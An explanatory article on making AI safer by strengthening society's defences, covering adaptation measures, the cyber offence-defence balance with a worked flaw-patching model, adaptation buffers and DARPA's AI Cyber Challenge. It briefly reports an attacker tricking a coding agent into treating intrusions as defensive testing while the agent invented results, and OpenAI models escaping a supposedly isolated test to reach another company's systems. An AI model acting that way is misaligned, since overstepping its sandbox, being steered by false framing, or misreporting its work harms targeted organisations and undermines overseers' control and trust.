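# Making AI safer by changing the world around it

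## What it means to make AI safer by changing its surroundings

Systemic safety is an approach to reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by changing the setting in which AI systems operate, and not only the systems themselves. That setting includes the software a model runs on, the organisations that use it, the laboratories and hospitals that its misuse might affect, and the laws that apply afterwards. The same model can do much more harm where computers are poorly defended. Much other work on AI safety focuses on the model, which researchers train to refuse dangerous requests and test for dangerous abilities. They also look for ways to keep its goals in line with what people want.

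### One threat in five steps

Phishers send messages posing as someone trustworthy to get a password, money or access to a computer. Spear phishers tailor each message to one person, which takes research and writing time for each victim. A language model can do that work for many victims at once. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses this threat to divide the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps.

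It begins with development, when a company builds a model that can write such emails. Diffusion follows, when the model becomes available to users. Use comes next, when a criminal has the model write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if one of the emails works and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's files. The impact is whatever follows. In this example, the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

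Society can intervene just before any of these steps. Capability-modifying measures act before development or diffusion and change which AI capabilities developers build or who can obtain them. Adaptation measures act later and reduce harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

| Kind of measure | What it tries to prevent or limit | Example in the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
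| Capability-modifying: development | A model that will do the criminal's work | The developer trains the model to refuse requests for deceptive emails |
| Capability-modifying: diffusion | Access for criminals | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and closes the accounts of customers who break its terms |
| Adaptation: avoid | Harmful use | Companies make the names and contact details of their staff harder to find |
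| Adaptation: defend | Initial harm | Software warns staff of suspicious emails, and a colleague must approve access to the most sensitive files |
| Adaptation: remedy | Impact | The manufacturer keeps false documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot rely on what they steal |

Some measures are hard to classify. Bernardi and colleagues count a prison sentence for phishing as avoidance rather than remedy, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of punishment deters criminals. Remedies can be as ordinary as insurance or a compensation scheme for people who lose money to an email scam, an example from Bernardi's shorter essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

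The scheme also covers unintended harms. Institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until no human can effectively oversee the ones that matter most. A government could avoid this by limiting automation in certain roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, defend against it by requiring human approval and audits, and remedy it by removing harmful AI decision-makers from their posts. The last resort against election manipulation is to rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done at least in part. Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme to help people think of measures. They do not claim that any of these would work well, and each still needs its own test.

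### Where the idea came from

Part of this idea was already present in machine-learning research, the branch of computer science behind modern AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four problems for the field. Robustness means building models that withstand attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. The fourth problem, "external safety", means using machine learning to reduce hazards in the setting where people deploy AI.

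The example of nuclear weapons shows why the setting matters even when the technology works. The weapons were reliable, but misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War still led to several close calls. Similarly, an AI system that does exactly what its operators ask is only as safe as the operators' decisions, and operators make some of their most important decisions in a crisis, with little time and poor information.

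An insecure setting is also dangerous because AI models run alongside ordinary software. An attacker who breaks into that software may take control of a well-behaved model or steal one that its developer had judged too dangerous to release.

These two worries led to two research directions. One was using machine learning for cybersecurity, to detect intruders and to find and eventually repair flaws in code. The other was using it to improve decisions, through forecasting and through systems that point leaders to considerations they have missed. Hendrycks and colleagues called the second direction speculative. Both apply machine learning to AI's surroundings, so external safety is narrower than adaptation, which also includes measures like staff training courses and insurance schemes.

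The area's name soon changed to "Systemic Safety". A later post that Hendrycks co-wrote uses this name and adds research on AI systems that cooperate well with people and with one another. It rates both cyberdefence and better decision-making two out of three for importance, below topics such as honesty in AI systems. It also records doubts about the cyberdefence work. One critic argues that keeping a model out of the wrong hands helps little if the model is about equally unsafe in anyone's hands. Another concern is that money for defence could pay for new methods of attack, so the post favours tools that are hard to use offensively, such as malware detectors.

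In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what it should not. For example, a login page might accept a specially written line of text in place of a password. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines where it is installed. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it before making it public, because a public description helps attackers as well as defenders.

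AI already helps with this work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites Google's Big Sleep. This AI agent helps security researchers find previously unknown vulnerabilities, and in 2025 it reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one.

### The case for adaptation

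Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why society cannot rely on capability-modifying measures alone. The first is that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. If costs keep falling, a government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to monitor ever smaller organisations, and perhaps one day individual citizens.

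This argument concerns a fixed level of ability, and it is weaker at the frontier. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a government can still monitor the few companies that build them, but it will find it much harder to confine any given ability to those companies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Once a closed model first shows an ability like writing persuasive phishing emails, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

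The second reason is that safeguards fail. Some developers release models without any. People who have a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away, and people who don't can often jailbreak it by finding a wording that gets round the refusals. Weights also leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request, and nobody can recall leaked copies. Developers of open-weight models have some better options than refusal training. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can protect against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

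The third reason is that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A model that knows no virology is less useful to a bioterrorist, but also to a student or a scientist trying to fight a disease. Writing a phishing email takes nearly the same skill as writing the persuasive personal emails that charities and sales offices want. A spam filter targets the fraud without making the model worse at writing legitimate emails.

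Societies have managed technology this way before. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. Some of these changed the car itself, so the example supports a mixture of measures more than adaptation alone. Climate policy also combines measures, with governments both cutting emissions and building flood defences. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

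The precedents also give reason to worry that society will respond too slowly. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that leaving a path to harm open even briefly could cause some permanent damage.

### Who should carry the burden

If a developer releases a model that writes phishing emails on request, and the response is to build better spam filters, everyone who uses email has to deal with the consequences of the developer's decision. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection that talk of resilience can make the spread of a technology sound inevitable and shift responsibility to people downstream, who must then adjust. It notes that technology companies have used the term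 in promotional material and in arguments against regulation.

A related fear is that adaptation will become an excuse for releasing unsafe models. Bernardi and colleagues worry most that readers might take their paper as a call to neglect capability-modifying measures, which they still consider crucial. Adaptation measures can fail too, and developers should not take risks with what they release just because those measures are in place.

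The two kinds of measure can also support each other. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to progressively larger groups. This restricts who can obtain the capability, and it is useful partly because it gives everyone else time to adapt. In turn, a country with good defences can allow more open models at an acceptable risk.

This addresses the objection that the two approaches are rivals in principle, but it does less to address the worry about incentives. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create. A developer who expects others to build the defences also has less reason to spend money on safeguards. Liability rules could shift some of the cost back to developers. Without such rules or something similar, the public may end up supplying most of the "complementary" measures.

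The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how far governments should rely on restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent AI would make things worse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also published by the institute, they consider nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, to be brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defences across society so that no single failure removes them all.

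Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, draws three further arguments from their case. Extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of harms that are anticipated but not yet demonstrated. They limit the liberty of actors who are not directly responsible for the harm. They also bypass the normal processes of government.

The main objection to resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is that it needs action and money from many more people than nonproliferation does. Restricting AI models requires cooperation from a limited number of developers, while protecting against phishing requires action in every office that uses email. Governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor blame sclerosis in the US federal government and the fact that officials find it easier to justify intervening on AI companies than on society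 at large. They warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

One can support resilience without sharing their view that AI is an ordinary technology. The post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that view, arguing that gradual early effects do not make a technology continuous with earlier ones. It still finds that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is exceptional, slowing down one's own defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones is especially dangerous.

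The remaining dispute is mostly about how bad one failure could be and how fast defences can grow. A successful phishing campaign leads to lost money and stolen data, but companies can improve their filters before the next one. An engineered pandemic might cause irreversible harm before defences improve. For such harms, even a temporary restriction is valuable because it gives people time to build defences. How far defences can keep up depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the attack.

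### Measuring resilience

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, and they describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess the risks, then identify and assess possible responses, and finally adopt the suitable ones and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step. For example, a bank might learn from a developer's tests that a new model writes convincing emails. It could compare a better filter with a rule that staff confirm every large payment by telephone, adopt one or both, and count the successful frauds over the following year. Even when the risk is well understood, the cycle can stall at the last step because institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate.

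Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried to make this capacity measurable for a whole country. They took their method from research on disasters, which uses indicators, measurable stand-ins for something that nobody can observe directly. Their indicators fall under three headings:

- Vulnerability, which here has a broader sense than a flaw in software, covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
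- Coping capacity covers what helps right after a shock, including emergency response teams and the rate at which organisations install patches.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term efforts, such as training security specialists and setting standards for critical infrastructure.

The results of a trial on Australia were hard to interpret. The country ranked in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024, and the rate of cyberattacks on businesses with ten or more employees was 30.5%, against an OECD average of about 19.5%. Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable data for other countries. Some of their indicators were also imprecise. For example, they used the number of developers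 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to stand in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most programmers are not security specialists.

In August 2026, Simons and colleagues reversed the framework to ask how a company's decisions about deploying AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, add to or reduce society's resilience. They wrote 16 indicators, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 associated keywords, and kept 142 passages that matched an indicator. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience suits its product strategy, such as security products, identity controls for agents, and tests of agents' capabilities. It was weaker on commitments that could work against the company's interests: fixed limits it would not cross, duties to shut agents down in an emergency, public reports of incidents, and remedies for people harmed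 by agents.

This gives some empirical support to the objection about shifting the burden, especially as Microsoft's guidance on recommended uses leaves much of the responsibility for safe deployment with customers. The support is limited because Simons and colleagues measured what one company discloses, so a missing passage does not prove that the company lacks the practice. They also have yet to check whether independent readers would sort the passages the same way.

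Indicators like these show how prepared a country or company appears to be, but they don't show whether a particular measure reduces harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues group measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next one. For cyberattacks, their examples are stronger login checks, isolating infected systems, restoring data from offline backups, and incident reporting. They judged current efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. Studies of disasters, climate and health suggest that such preparation can reduce damage and speed recovery, but few studies have tested it against harms from AI.

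This is partly because the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single actor has much incentive to pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set aside up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

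More money would not remove every difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several goals for resilience research, including better public understanding of AI scams and institutions that recover faster from disruption. It identifies the main challenge as preparing for unknown kinds of future incidents. A company can test its spam filter on last year's phishing emails, but it has no examples of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

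## Theories of whether attack or defence gains more from AI

An AI model that finds flaws in a company's software can help the company repair them or help a criminal break in. Which of them gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative difficulty of attack and defence. The idea comes from the study of war, where it originally described how easily one state's army could capture another's territory.

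### What the balance measures

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines the balance between attack and defence relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so there is no single balance for AI, or even for cyberattacks. For example, a bank might be good at preventing the theft of customer data and bad at keeping its website online during an attack.

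One common measure of the balance between attack and defence is a cost ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This measure assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption and write the attacker's expected success as a function, E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. They then ask how expected success changes when A and D grow in the same proportion.

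In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn notes that people use the balance to describe how likely anyone is to attack, how much damage follows, how vulnerable a country is to coercion, or how difficult an attack is. He thinks it is probably not very useful to work out which side is ahead, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way. A theory can still help by showing which measures push it furthest.

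### What happens when both sides invest more

A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, because an attacker can go round it. If the country doubles its spending and closes the gap, the wall becomes much more than twice as effective. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by attacking through Belgium. Cost was a significant reason France had not extended the line.

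They find the same pattern in the search for zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities that the developers and users don't yet know about. When both sides search only a little, each finds a few of the many flaws, rarely the same ones. More investment in searching therefore helps the attacker at first, because it finds more flaws that the defender has missed. But the number of flaws is finite, so a defender who keeps investing more eventually finds nearly all of them, and the advantage shifts to the defender.

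This result depends on several conditions, among them that the defender can stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and that it can cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires 10 accurate missiles at a warship, the ship fires one interceptor at each, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through, or 20 if both sides fire ten times as many. The ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way, so the attacker keeps gaining as the numbers grow.

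### A worked model

The following model is illustrative and does not estimate the number of flaws in any real software. It adds to Garfinkel and Dafoe's account the fact that a known flaw remains until someone writes and installs a patch.

Suppose that a piece of software has N flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other side. The defender fixes a share f of its finds in time, meaning before the attacker can use them. The defender therefore removes any given flaw with probability f × p, and the attacker is left with this many usable flaws:

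N × p × (1 − f × p)

With 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Share of finds fixed in time | Each side finds 10% of flaws | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (f = 1) | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Four fifths (f = 0.8) | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Half (f = 0.5) | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| One fifth (f = 0.2) | 9.8 | 45 | 73.8 |

The top row reproduces Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which the attacker gains at first and then loses. In the bottom row, the attacker only gains. The number of usable flaws peaks when p equals 1/(2f). If f is one half or less, p can't exceed that value, so the defender never benefits when both sides get better at finding flaws.

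Even past the peak, the defender may be worse off than when it started. In the second row, it faces fewer usable flaws as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it still faces 25, compared with nine at p = 0.1. If both sides found every flaw, a defender that started at p = 0.1 would have to fix more than about 91% of them in time to be better off than before.

Fixing flaws quickly also becomes more valuable as both sides get better at finding them. Raising f from 0.2 to 0.8 removes less than one usable flaw when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, but almost 49 when each side finds nine tenths.

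The number of usable flaws is only a rough guide to harm. An attacker who needs only one flaw may do as well with 25 as with 74. Other attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that this would favour the defender. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − f) usable flaws, which is zero if the defender fixes them all in time. But if the defender fixes only a fifth in time and each side finds 90%, the attacker still has 72 usable flaws, only slightly fewer than before.

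This helps to explain why the security researcher Eric Rescorla's views have changed. In 2005, Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws achieved little because attackers were unlikely to rediscover the ones defenders found. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) now expects attackers with similar tools to find the same flaws and use them before defenders can deploy patches. Software maintainers are already receiving duplicate reports from researchers using AI, which is some sign of this overlap.

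The model also covers just one period and assumes that nobody writes new code. Fixes last, which helps the defender over time. Even in the bottom row of the table, a defender who finds 90% of the flaws and fixes a fifth of those removes 18 out of 100, leaving 82 for the next period. The total falls if developers add fewer than 18 new flaws per period, but grows despite the better tools if they add more.

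AI affects both numbers. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI review to reduce the number of flaws in each line of new code, but take no position on whether growth in the amount of code will outweigh this. Patches can also introduce flaws. The best time to find a flaw is before release, when there are no users' machines to patch. For code that a developer tests this way, f is close to 1.

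Finally, one side may have a better model than the other. Suppose that both sides find half of the flaws, and then a better model lets the defender find 90%. If the defender fixes everything it finds in time, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 25 to five. If it fixes only a fifth of the flaws it finds, they fall from 45 to 41. This is the reasoning behind giving defenders early access, which a later section covers. But early access does little for an organisation that cannot act on what it finds.

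Even a large lead in AI may not help against some threats. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of models that predict how proteins behave. A very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker model.

### The case for defenders in the long run

Software developers own the code that attackers want to exploit. They can test it before release and change its design, while attackers have to work with whatever the developers publish. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that a new version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified. A previous round with an older Claude model had led to 22 security fixes.

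Mozilla's Bobby Holley concluded from this that attackers will lose a long-held advantage if finding every flaw becomes easy. Attackers have been able to spend months of human effort on finding a single flaw that automated tools could not find. Holley reported that Mozilla had found no type of flaw that humans can find and the new model cannot. Holley also argued that defects are finite, so developers can eventually remove them.

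The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, on the condition that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. This condition is the assumption behind the top row of the table. Firefox comes close to meeting it because Mozilla writes the code and distributes the updates itself. Rescorla objects that Firefox is also a poor guide to other software because Mozilla had early access to the model. Most developers will be searching for vulnerabilities at the same time as attackers.

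Defenders may have a long-run advantage inside their own networks as well. An intruder still has to look around, reach the valuable files and copy or encrypt them, and each step leaves traces. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage, because they control every part of the network and can watch all of it if they pay for the tools.

Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks AI could improve security in the long run if technology suppliers use it to find and fix weaknesses throughout the life of their products, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Until they do, Horne warns, organisations that have neglected basic precautions will become more exposed. Horne recommends familiar measures, such as connecting fewer systems to the outside world, installing updates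 quickly and watching for intruders, and asks company boards to treat cyber risk as a business risk. Horne's article, *Retaining Defensive Advantage in the Age of Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, first appeared as a letter in the *Financial Times* in April 2026.

### Why attackers may gain first

Attackers lose little when an attack fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to make money. It can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and a few successes pay for all the failures. Attackers also don't bear the losses from what they break, so if an exploit crashes a machine, they move on to the next one. A hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose a system its patients depend on, so it has to test the patch first, and attackers can use that time.

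*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into treating the attacks as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 organisations, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It also invented results, so the human operators had to check its work.

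AI models have improved since then. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. By July, the strongest closed models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended and testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do rather than how often criminals would succeed.

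Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, also judge that attackers gain more in the short term. They add that the same technology might later spread good defensive practice. Professional security testing relies on scarce experts and a lot of manual work, and many organisations get too little of it. An AI agent that does this testing cheaply could help them.

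The political scientist Rebecca Slayton, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs to build and manage a capable organisation, and that those costs differ from one actor to another. She considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that offence has a natural advantage because an attacker needs to find one way in while the defender must guard every one. On her account, AI could help some defenders and leave others worse off.

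### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations do not invest more in security as threats grow, although most arguments about the offence-defence balance assume that defenders do. They use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those with old systems and few security staff, which are slow to adopt new defences. Companies such as Google, by contrast, spend heavily on security and can turn new research into working defences.

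In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

Such organisations have often escaped attack because attacking them was not worth the effort. Suppose that a small company would pay a £50,000 ransom and that one attempt in 200 succeeds. The expected return on each attempt is £250, less than the cost of several days of a skilled criminal's time. The NCSC found that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about £65 using AI. At that price the attack is worth trying, even though the company is no richer and its defences are no weaker than before.

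Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove other limits on attackers. People with little technical knowledge can get step-by-step help. Investigators often identify criminals by their habits, such as reused code and working hours, and attacks run by AI may show fewer of these. AI also makes it quicker to turn a published patch into an exploit, because the patch shows the flaw. One of the two authors exploited several serious vulnerabilities within hours by giving an older Claude model their public descriptions and access to the code's history.

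The breach at the credit agency Equifax shows why better tools may not be enough to close the gap. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, which Equifax used to build web applications, announced a serious vulnerability. Equifax staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. AI that tracks a company's software might well have found the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory, and the company had not done so.

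Trailing-edge organisations will get some benefits without effort. If AI helps a large supplier write safer software, its customers receive the improvement in an update. Tools that monitor a network or list its software are harder to spread, because every organisation has a different mixture of systems and must pay to fit the tools to its own. Waiting until after an attack to modernise old systems is risky, because the work can take years and, if many organisations are attacked at once, they will all be trying to hire the same few experts.

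Murphy and Stone's figures show that many organisations are badly prepared, but not that AI has already increased the harm. The evidence on actual attacks is mixed. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI-run campaigns have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and they conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. They also describe an incident that makes this less reassuring. In July 2026, several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

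Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea of the trailing edge to countries. A country that relies on another's AI for its defence can lose that defence at short notice. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July.

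### Building AI attackers for defence

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must build AI agents that attack. Security teams have long hired people to break into their own systems, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones an intruder would use or combine, or how. If attackers now use AI to probe thousands of systems, human testers cannot keep up. Training models to refuse harmful requests will not stop these attackers, who can remove the refusals from open-weight models.

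They propose better tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained to discover vulnerabilities in real software. These agents should operate only in closed practice networks under audit. Developers would then use what the agents learn to train other models that can only defend.

The obvious risk is that the attacking agents, or their methods, will escape. Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may help malicious actors find and exploit them. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt the plan's reliance on closed networks, because OpenAI also thought its test environment was isolated. But a ban on such agents would mainly restrict people willing to obey it. The worked model also suggests that an organisation that already knows of more flaws than it can fix will gain little from an agent that finds more.

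Defenders can also use AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response, according to UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC. Automating the response could raise f the most, but an automatic system that acts wrongly can itself cause an outage.

### Adaptation buffers

If attackers gain first and defenders later, it matters how long defenders have to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and the ones anyone can obtain an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can get ready.

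Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI capabilities from malicious actors indefinitely. Like Bernardi and colleagues, she expects the necessary monitoring to spread as capabilities get cheaper. She compares it with controlling nuclear weapons if they needed so little uranium that inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

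Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, for example by keeping their newest models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities more clearly, so that preparation starts earlier. Toner supports both, and would use the time for measures such as training the operators of power and water systems, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. In the worked model, the buffer is time to raise f before the attacker's p goes up.

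Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, indicate how much of a buffer remains. British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in web browsers. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, whereas the most capable closed models did so in about 20 cases. However, it completed the attack on the 32-step simulated network once in ten attempts, so the buffer has already begun to run out for attacks on weakly defended companies.

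Toner accepts that the strategy may fail. The buffer could be too short for the changes needed, or several threats could arrive at once. A new technique might also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She does not apply the argument to the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

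### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that society should shift the balance towards defence by choosing to speed up technologies that make defence easier. Examples include more secure software, and better ventilation and vaccines against disease. This approach is known as defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin also wanted these defences to be decentralised, so that people would not have to trust a single government or company to protect them.

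*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that no technology has a fixed balance between attack and defence, because its effect depends on how states respond to it. Some defensive technologies can be very destabilising. Anti-missile systems are the standard example. A country that can shoot down its rival's missiles no longer has to fear retaliation, so the rival may feel less safe and build more missiles or even strike first. The essay still considers some defensive acceleration promising for AI, and especially for biotechnology, if people pursue it carefully and on a large enough scale.

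The objection is strongest for weapons that deter other states. A rival is unlikely to see a hospital patching its computers or filtering its air as preparation for an attack, and many of the measures in Buterin's proposal are of this kind. Whether a technology can be kept defensive is a harder practical question, since attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws.

Some people doubt that technology shifts the balance much. The writer Tabarrok supported this view with a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has discouraged countries from using them, and a criminal who can attack anonymously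 has less reason to fear retaliation.

### When no affordable defence exists

All of these strategies assume that a workable defence exists or can be developed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen otherwise in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating globally.

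Bostrom's best-known example imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Some people would want to use them, and no city could protect itself from all of those people. In the worked model, this is the case where f is zero, so better finding helps only the attacker. A single successful attack would also be catastrophic. An adaptation buffer would delay the disaster but give no one a way to prevent it.

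The remaining option would be to stop people from obtaining or using the technology. Bostrom discussed much more intensive surveillance and stronger global government as possible ways to do this, but recognised that both carry serious dangers. He treated the hypothesis as an open question.

Cyberattacks fit this extreme case poorly, because developers can repair software and organisations can restore data from backups. Biology is more worrying. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage there and that AI may increase it. But a society can defend itself without a cure for every engineered disease by checking orders for dangerous DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which Toner suggests doing during the buffer.

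## DARPA's contest for systems that find and fix flaws

In software, researchers can already test how much AI helps defenders. The worked model in the previous section depended on how many flaws each side finds and what share the defender fixes in time. From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a public contest to improve both the finding and the fixing. Entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) built systems that searched real open-source software for vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them without human help. Hospitals, utilities and banks depend on such software. ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, joined the contest in March 2024, according to the agency's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

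### The rules and the planted flaws

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven went on to the final in 2025. Each finalist received $2 million, according to the security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second in the final. The top three teams won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) said after the semifinal that teams had to agree to release their systems publicly to accept a prize and compete in the final.

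In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues give the fullest account of the final. Many of them were on the winning team or helped run the contest, so they had access to its records but also a stake in how it looks. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

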